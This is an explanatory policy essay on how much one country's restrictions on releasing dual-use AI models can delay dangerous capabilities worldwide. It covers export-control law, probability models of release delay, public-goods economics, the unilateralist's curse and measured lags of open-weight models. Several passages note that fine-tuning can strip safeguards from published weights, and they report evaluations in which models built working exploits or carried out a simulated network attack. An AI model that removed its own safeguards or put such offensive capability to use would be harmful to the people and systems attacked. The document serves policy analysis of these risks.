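# How far one country can reduce global risks by restricting the release of dual-use AI

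## What does it mean to restrict the release of an AI model in one country?

A release restriction is a rule that limits who may receive or use an AI model. Governments consider such rules for dual-use models, which are useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. Biology is the leading example, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. Suppose country A forbids a company on its territory to publish such a model. Eight months later, a university in country B, which has no such rule, posts a comparable model on a public website. Anyone can now download it, including people in country A. The company has still obeyed the law, but whether the restriction has made the world safer depends largely on how capable the second model is and who was waiting for it.

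The concern behind such rules is fairly recent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These were general language models, the kind behind chatbots. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), four leading developers have disclosed that their models' biological expertise frequently exceeds that of human experts. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or their functions. Unlike chatbots, which can explain a procedure to a beginner, they produce sequences and structures that are mostly meaningful only to specialists.

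### Weights, copies and servers

For practical purposes, a trained model is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model, or alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new material. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight. Under hosted access, the file stays on the provider's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model.

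The record behind *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, includes a case in which OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state-affiliated groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations. OpenAI told the agency that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. OpenAI sells hosted access and so had an interest in the comparison, but its technical point is correct. The agency also inferred from the episode that some adversaries may use hosted models even where open ones are available.

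Nobody can take published weights back. A developer can delete the original page and a court can order a website to do the same, but neither removes the copies on private disks, and the developer does not know who made them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also bypass the safeguards built into a published model, for example by fine-tuning it. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models that cover the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. A restriction on weights therefore has to come before publication, because afterwards a government can limit little besides the next version.

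The leading American and Chinese models already differ in this way. The American ones are hosted, so their developers, and increasingly the US government, can cut off access. Anyone can download the Chinese ones and run them anywhere. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* centres its advice to companies on this difference.

### Four kinds of national restriction

The most direct rule is a ban on publishing model weights, or a requirement to get a licence first. It binds developers in the country and any website there that distributes their files, but not developers abroad. In the United States, it would also raise a constitutional question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, developers would need a licence to speak, and American courts are hostile to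 such requirements. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, whether or not weights are found to be speech.

A government can instead restrict only foreign users' access to a hosted model. The provider must then identify its customers and turn some away, which can be difficult. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that when the US Commerce Department imposed such a limit on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time and disabled both models worldwide. China has since proposed its own export controls on AI models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models if it chooses.

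A country can also ban the use of foreign models at home, which binds residents, local firms and the cloud companies that would host the models for them. NTIA observed that because developers usually publish weights online, a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them also has to block some foreign websites. Such restrictions can have motives other than safety. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* recounts that some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A ban on use looks like weak protection against a pathogen, because it has no force in other countries and a person at home who is prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to obey it.

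The remaining approach is to withhold the dangerous part and release the rest. A government can require developers to leave certain data out of training, hold a hazardous dataset securely itself, or require providers to switch off a function. These rules bind developers and whoever holds the data. The advantage of leaving data out of training over the other restrictions is that a copy of the weights in country C lacks the same knowledge as the original. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites recent evidence that filtering harmful topics out of training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it describes the technical methods for making such models safer as immature. Anyone who has the missing data can try to train the knowledge back in, so the protection depends on how well access to that data is controlled.

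None of these rules binds the university in country B. Country A can hinder the university only by withholding something it needs, such as a dataset or an earlier model to build on.

### Export control and foreign supply

Much of the law behind these restrictions comes from export control, which requires suppliers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through a list of controlled items and a licensing system.

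The definition of an export in the U.S. Code (2021) also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in Boston shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the code to Brazil and may need a licence. Citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. Administrations have applied the rule very differently. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalled on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the rule because it was concerned about domestic business.

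The deemed-export rule fits hosted models awkwardly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the rule to technology and source code but not to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A person who types questions into a hosted model ordinarily receives only answers, not the weights or any of the developer's code.

Open publication creates a larger gap. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified software or technology falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exceptions are some encryption software and files for making firearms. Read literally, this means a developer needs a licence to send a controlled model to one foreign customer but not to release it to everyone. Writing before the June 2026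 directive, Cremean (2025) found in *AI Export Controls* that the existing American controls on AI software covered only niche, closed-weight systems. She argues that agencies have held back because many broader software controls would be ineffective. Khawam is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once weights are public.

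Congress states in the U.S. Code that multilateral controls are the most effective, and that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective". Before officials classify a technology as emerging, they must consider its development in foreign countries, how controls may affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread abroad. They may impose controls even if these factors weigh against doing so. The Secretary of State must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of countries that coordinate their control lists. If the regime has not added it within three years, the agency in charge decides whether national security warrants continuing the unilateral controls.

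Foreign availability is an older and more exact test, based on whether buyers can get a comparable item from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a non-US source, be available in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective, and be of comparable quality. A company whose licence application has failed can submit evidence, such as foreign catalogues and photographs, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If the conditions are met, the department lifts the national-security control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason not to. The President may override that result on national-security grounds, but must then pursue negotiations with the supplying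 governments to end the foreign supply.

If country A is the United States, the university's model meets the test's conditions on availability and foreign origin, because anyone can download it and it comes from abroad. Quantity matters for machine tools but is hardly an issue for a file that people can copy at almost no cost. The remaining condition is quality, which the regulation defines by function, technological approach, performance thresholds and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. For a dangerous model, this last item matters most. A substitute is another model that serves the same harmful purpose well enough. It may trail the leaders on general benchmarks, and a model that beats them on those benchmarks may be useless for that purpose.

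In other respects the procedure is outdated. It covers only national-security controls and relies on a 1979 act that Congress has largely repealed, although the 2018 statute requires a process for a similar assessment. The text in force in June 2026 still listed Estonia and Romania as controlled countries, alongside North Korea. For those countries, the test is whether a control limits their military potential, but a person who plans to release a pathogen may have no state backing. Even the four-month deadline is long for this field, given that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the most advanced proprietary ones.

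### Measuring whether a restriction works

The foreign availability test gives a yes-or-no answer for a single date. A restriction can fail that test today and still have been useful in the months before, so it helps to measure its effect by degree.

The simplest measure is delay, meaning how many months later an actor obtains a capability because of the restriction. In the opening case, the delay is eight months for someone who will take whichever model appears first, zero for someone who already has a substitute, and more than eight months for someone who cannot get the university's model to run. A second measure is the number of people who lack the capability at a given date but would otherwise have had it. The date must be stated because the number may be large in month three and small by month twelve. The measure closest to what governments care about is expected harm avoided. This is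 the sum of each harmful outcome's probability times its size without the restriction, minus the same sum with it.

A restriction can keep a model from most people without stopping any of those who mean harm. In an invented example, 10,000 people would have downloaded the company's model, and five of them meant harm. When the university's model appears, 9,000 of the 10,000 never download it. The restriction has then stopped 90% of users, but the five have the strongest reason to look for the second model. If they all find it, the restriction has delayed them by eight months and stopped none of them. Now suppose that each year in which the five have such a model adds a one-in-2,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is five expected deaths a year, so an eight-month delay removes about 3.3. The added chance must include only the model's uplift, which is the improvement in a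 person's chance of completing a task that comes from using the model, since one of the five might have succeeded without it. And if the five then stay active for eight months longer, in a world no better prepared, the delay only postpones the 3.3 expected deaths.

A restriction can also increase expected harm. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American export rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk from them.

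All of these figures compare the world with the restriction to a world without it, which nobody can observe. NTIA organised its inquiry around this comparison. It used the term marginal risk for the risk that open weights add to what would exist anyway, and reported that the size of this risk was unknown for foreign military and intelligence research. It is easy to overestimate what a ban achieves. For example, a ban on publishing weights has no effect if the company in country A would have kept them private anyway, out of caution or for profit.

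A restriction's effect can also be underestimated, because developers learn from one another's releases. The NTIA report noted that leading laboratories had already built models of similar capability using the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Had Meta kept Llama 2 to itself, those models would presumably have come later or been worse. A government may therefore forecast too short a delay if it relies on how quickly country B caught up while country A was publishing freely. Displacement, the movement of users from a restricted model to one supplied from another jurisdiction, tends to shorten the delay by bringing country B's developers customers and money, which may bring forward a successor to the model that country A was worried about.

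## How much delay can one country's restriction buy?

The public gets a capability when a developer in any country first publishes a model that has it. A restriction in country A stops A's developers from publishing such a model, so it can delay public access at most from the date they would have published until the date a developer elsewhere does. If a developer elsewhere would have published first, the restriction causes no delay.

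Every input in the two cases below is invented for illustration. Both cases assume that developers obey the law, that nobody steals the weights, and that a country that restricts release never lifts the restriction.

### Case 1: many developers can produce the capability

Suppose five developers in five countries are working towards the same capability. Each would publish it at an average rate of once a year, and is as likely to publish in one week as in any other. Someone waiting for one particular developer would wait 12 months on average. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the standard result that the rates of independent routes to a capability add up. Together the five developers have a rate of five releases a year, so someone who will take the model from any of them would wait 12/5, or 2.4, months on average.

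If country A restricts release, four developers remain and the expected wait rises from 2.4 months to 12/4, or 3 months. That is a delay of 0.6 months, about 18 days. The delay is short because the restriction only matters when A's developer would have been first, which happens one time in five. In those cases, the public waits another three months on average for the next developer's release, and a fifth of three months is 0.6.

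| Countries restricting | Expected wait for the first release | Added by the latest country to join | Chance of a release within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months | – | 99% |
| One | 3 months | 0.6 months | 98% |
| Two | 4 months | 1 month | 95% |
| Three | 6 months | 2 months | 86% |
| Four | 12 months | 6 months | 63% |
| Five | No release | No limit | 0% |

The first three countries to join add a total of 3.6 months of delay. The fourth adds six months, and the fifth stops publication altogether. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last countries to join, whichever they are. If A joined last, its restriction would stop publication.

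The last row holds only if there are exactly five developers. If an overlooked country had a sixth that would publish only once in ten years, the expected wait with the other five restricted would be ten years. That is still fifty times the original 2.4 months, so a group of countries can gain a great deal without including everyone, provided it includes every developer likely to publish soon. A single country's restriction also buys more delay when that country has a larger share of the developers. If A had six of ten equally fast developers, its restriction alone would raise the expected wait from 1.2 months to 3, three times the gain it had with one developer in five.

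Something like Case 1 has already happened with biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, performed comparably. Judging by that test, an American ban on publishing gpt-oss-120b would have caused no delay, because substitutes were already available.

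### Case 2: one country leads

Now suppose A's company is ready to publish today and its nearest followers will publish in four months. A's restriction delays the first publication by the full four months, because A's company would certainly have been first. According to Commey, four months is at the short end of the range that the UK AI Security Institute found for cyber capabilities in July 2026.

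As long as A stays ahead, the restriction delays public access to each new level of capability by the same four months. If A's company reaches new levels at months 0, 12 and 24, the public gets them at months 4, 16 and 28, so the delay does not grow from one level to the next.

A may not stay ahead. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that national leads in AI last months, not years, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figures are old, and Abiri is arguing against dropping safety rules to win a race, but a short lead also limits what a restriction can achieve. If A has lost its lead by month 12, its restriction adds four months of delay at the first level and none at the second.

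How much the four-month delay reduces the risk depends partly on when countermeasures arrive. Suppose better outbreak detection, vaccine stocks and other measures end the danger 24 months after A's model, and the risk of an attack is constant from publication until then. The restriction shortens the world's exposure from 24 months to 20, or by about 17%. A 6% chance of an attack over the whole period would fall to about 5%.

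That result depends on the assumption that risk is constant. If the risk starts at zero on publication and rises steadily as people learn to use the model, a four-month delay removes about 31% of the total, because countermeasures arrive before users have had time to become most dangerous. If the risk instead rises over time regardless of when the model is published, for example because laboratory equipment keeps getting cheaper, the delay removes only the first four months, when the risk is lowest, or about 3% of the total.

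The assumption that countermeasures will be ready on a fixed date matters even more. A government may refuse to pay for them until the danger is public, or defenders may need the model itself to learn what they are defending against. If the work takes 24 months and starts only on publication, a four-month delay moves the world's exposure from months 0–24 to months 4–28 without shortening it. Each month of work that defenders finish before publication shortens the exposure by a month.

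A government that restricts a model therefore has good reason to let defenders use it in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which studies such windows of early access, gives the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Mozilla could do this quickly because it controls the software and can send users an update. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender finishes before an adversary obtains a substitute and before the public release. If the defender needs two years on average and the adversary three months, the defender has about an 11% chance of succeeding within a one-year window, and no longer window raises that chance above one in nine.

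When followers are at different distances behind A, A gains most from coordinating with the closest one. Suppose country B will publish at month 4 and country C at month 15. If B joins A's restriction, the first publication moves to month 15 and the exposure falls from 20 months to nine. If only C joins, B still publishes at month 4 and the exposure stays at 20 months.

### Weakest links and best shots

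When countries act separately but all share the result, economists can analyze that result as a public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they help pay for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Economists usually assume that the amount supplied is the sum of what everyone contributes. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, as with a flood wall that different households build in sections. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone contributes.

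Another economist, Scott Barrett, applied these rules to global problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, since one country that fails to eliminate the disease foils the effort. Knowing how to make polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because an American charity paid for the research and the whole world uses the result. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in any country puts all the others at risk. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing an attack, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the others. He expects them to put more into limiting the damage at home.

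Publishing a model follows the best-shot rule, because one developer's weights can supply everyone. Preventing publication follows the weakest-link rule, because one developer can defeat it by publishing. Some countermeasures also follow the best-shot rule. If A's restriction delays publication by four months, A's scientists can use that time to work on a vaccine without waiting for any other government to agree.

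The weakest-link rule is too pessimistic about delay, however. Smallpox was not eradicated while it survived in even one country, but in Case 2, A fails to prevent publication and still removes a sixth of the exposure. In Case 1, even the first country to restrict adds some delay. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a wider family that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Delay in Case 1 is closer to this kind of good. This is somewhat encouraging for coordination, since *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that institutions for weaker-link goods can improve on what countries would do separately, without an outside enforcer.

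The comparison is too optimistic about incentives. Weakest-link goods usually suffer least from free riding, in which people rely on others to contribute. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed this and showed the most free riding under the best-shot rule. Someone who knows that a low contribution will hurt everyone, including herself, has a reason to contribute. The last country with smallpox had such a reason because, as Barrett's chapter explains, it could eradicate the disease and stop paying for vaccination once all the others had eliminated it. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, Barrett recalls in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*.

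The last country still publishing a dangerous model has much less reason to stop, because it would be the only country offering the capability openly and would attract users from every country that had restricted it. Commey lists wider adoption, a weaker competitor and control of a technical standard as things a developer can gain by publishing, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. This fits Barrett's category of mutual restraint better than his category of weakest links, and *Why Cooperate?* gives each a separate chapter. His earlier chapter for the task force uses the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as an example. All countries may be better off if everyone bans them, yet each may prefer to keep using some while the others stop. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett also describes how countries that cut pollution can drive industry and its pollution to countries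 that do not. Restrictions displace AI users in much the same way. In Case 1, the country whose restriction would achieve the most therefore also has the most to gain by refusing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful publication can happen even if nobody is seeking profit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want what is best for the world, each of whom can take some action without the others' consent. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the action still goes ahead if just one agent overestimates it by enough. This becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

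One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it, arguing that the benefits of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the harm of helping more countries build the bomb.

If each of *N* independent agents has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors and an action whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance that someone acts is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

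Suppose the five agents are governments deciding whether to allow publication of a model that would do more harm than good. If A rules it out, the chance that someone allows it falls from 58% to 50%. This eight-point reduction is much larger than in Case 1, where A's restriction lowers the chance of a release within a year by only about one percentage point. A's restriction has less effect in Case 1 because the developers there keep trying, while each agent in the curse decides once. If the five governments reconsidered independently in each of three years, the chance that at least one would allow publication would be 93%, and A's refusal would lower it only to 87%.

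Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents can often escape the unilateralist's curse by deferring to existing institutions, including the law. They add that national law does not help when a problem crosses borders and no international law covers it, because the nation most optimistic about the action is the most likely to permit it. A's restriction solves the problem among A's own companies but not among governments.

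A government can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse by itself. The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions, which *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) uses as its starting point. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less, so a careful bidder bids below her own estimate. Similarly, a government that is alone in wanting to allow publication should ask what the others have noticed. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, an agent that is the only one able to act should go ahead if its estimate of the action's value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations for each of two agents and to a full standard deviation for each of four.

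The best-known objection to the unilateralist's curse is that the world owes a lot to people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disagreed. They also admit that the historical record does not clearly support them, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes up. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have suppressed initiative so heavily that the curse was a useful counterweight. The objection is a fair warning against using the curse to argue for restricting any particular model, because the curse shows that harmful models will be published too often, but not which models are harmful. When publication would do more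 good than harm, having many independent developers is an advantage, because one of them will almost certainly publish.

### When releases are not independent

Case 1 and the curse assume that actors behave independently. Commey acknowledges that the model behind the Case 1 formula leaves out common shocks and learning between actors. In practice, developers read the same papers, and governments may rely on the same safety tests.

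Shared influences make a single restriction less useful. If a new training method lets all five developers publish in the same week, A's restriction delays publication by a few days at most. Governments can also share an influence. If all five rely on the same faulty evaluation, they all make the same decision, and the chance that at least one allows a harmful model falls from 58% to 16%. But A's refusal no longer lowers that chance, because whenever A would have allowed publication, the other four would have too.

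A's restriction may also lead other developers to speed up, because they gain A's customers, or slow down, because they can no longer build on A's models. In Case 1, if the other four work a quarter faster, their combined rate returns to five releases a year and the restriction causes no delay. If they work a quarter slower, the expected wait is four months, and the restriction delays the release by 1.6 months instead of 0.6. The wait is also four months if their pace stays the same but A's example persuades one other country to restrict. A forecast that ignores these reactions can be wrong by more than the delay it predicts.

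Beliefs about other countries also matter, even when they are mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

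## How soon do restricted capabilities appear elsewhere?

Several organisations now measure the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A government considering whether to restrict a model therefore has better information than Rotblat, who could only guess how close Germany was to a bomb. When one country leads, the lag is roughly the longest that its restriction can delay the capability's appearance elsewhere.

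Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag from an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for cyber skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual Chinese models: CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own cyber estimate in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

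| Comparison with the leading models | Date | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general index | From 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
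| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | June 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and measured how long it had been since the leading model was no better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had clearly reached the level of GPT-5, but whether it had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro depends on how one treats measurement error. Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as level with an older leader if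 it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

The seven-month figure for Chinese models differs from the open-weight estimates partly because those estimates also count American models, such as Meta's Llama series. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, the next open model would probably come from China, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide in that case.

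The estimated lag depends even more on who chooses the benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI, which fixed its tests in advance and included some that are not public, put the lag at eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A likely reason, which Epoch also gives, is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the public tests. Private tests can overstate the gap if the tester runs the open model through an outside company that serves a degraded version.

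AISI tested its two models in two ways. Seventy short tasks measured separate skills, at levels from a technically minded beginner to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on these tasks. Simulated networks measured whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 on these, which had come out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Together, the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI warns against drawing inferences from these results about capabilities other than cyber.

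AISI adds that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The same caution applies to every figure in the table. A lag measures how long ago the leading models reached the level that open models have reached now, but a government that restricts today's best model needs to know how long open models will take to match it. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from another index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is little help in predicting when an open model will reach 60. Open models will probably take longer than the past lag to catch up after a sudden jump by the leading models, and less time after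 a breakthrough of their own.

The starting date is also uncertain because leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, as Epoch notes, so a capability may be older than its first public appearance. Even after an open-weight model catches up, running it may require expensive servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leaders within a year. For someone who wants to work at home without a provider watching, that longer interval may be closer to the substitution time, the time an actor needs to obtain a substitute.

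### The missing measurement in biology

None of these government evaluations adequately estimates the lag in dangerous biological capabilities. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test did not measure accuracy, and a detailed answer can be wrong. Whether a model refuses also matters less when its weights are open, because users can remove the refusals.

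CAISI's science tests are slightly more relevant. On FrontierScience, a set of hard physics, chemistry and biology questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, against 72% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. A model may do well on olympiad questions and still be of little use to someone whose experiment has failed, so these scores alone don't establish that DeepSeek has almost no lag behind Opus 4.6, which came out only two months earlier. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on scientific knowledge, cyber, software and mathematics in November 2025, but its later assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI covered only cyber. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now exceed its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, but this figure doesn't show when an open-weight model reached the same level.

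In OpenAI's tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on tacit laboratory knowledge, which suggests that the lag in this kind of knowledge was short in August 2025. One developer's result at one date cannot show whether the lag has since grown. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give every major open and closed model the same unpublished laboratory questions when it was released, and score the answers for accuracy. For now, a government that assumes a four-month lag in biology is relying on an estimate from other subjects.

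### How an average hides one capability

CAISI calculates its overall scores with item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when the two are equal, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability increases. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, the estimated chance for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 7%.

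The formula gives the same 7% for a software task and a biology task of equal difficulty, because each model has only one ability score. In CAISI's tests, the gap varied widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five points behind GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience, but CAISI estimated that it scored 32% on a set of difficult cyber challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An eight-month average would mislead a government concerned with only one of these subjects.

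Even within one subject, an average can mislead about how soon a capability will appear, because a model can be far behind on one task and still succeed at another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Moonshot's model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. At the most serious level, which gives the attacker control of the target, it succeeded on none of 41 flaws, while the leading models managed 20 on average. On a simulated corporate network, however, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of its ten attempts, work that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, but UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it a way in.

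A model can also be a good enough substitute while months behind the leaders. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which it had placed six to seven months behind on cyber, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In biology, nobody can tell from the general figures whether an open-weight model is already a good enough substitute.

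### How followers catch up

The slowest way to catch up is to train a comparable model independently. Pretraining builds the model's basic abilities and uses most of the computing power, and post-training then refines how it performs particular tasks. Followers usually have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

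Followers can save some of this cost by using what others have published. They may avoid a failed experiment by reading a research paper, or skip pretraining by starting from open weights. The city government of Rio de Janeiro, for example, built its model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without having its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, collects its answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, then trains its own model to reproduce them. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues that this turns part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem. It adds that distillation does not fully explain the Chinese developers' success, since they also have world-class researchers and strong pretrained models.

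Post-training can bring large gains quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as attributing every improvement over GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, to post-training on the same base model. The statement does not show that Z.ai distilled anyone else's model, though American companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation more generally. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted distillation by several of them, including Z.ai and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked an attempt to extract protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

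A follower that lacks chips can rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this became common. From October 2023, American rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies.

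Theft is the fastest way for a restricted capability to spread. Someone who copies the weights from the developer's servers doesn't have to train a model, and rules about whom the developer may supply don't prevent theft.

### Why dependence makes withholding more effective

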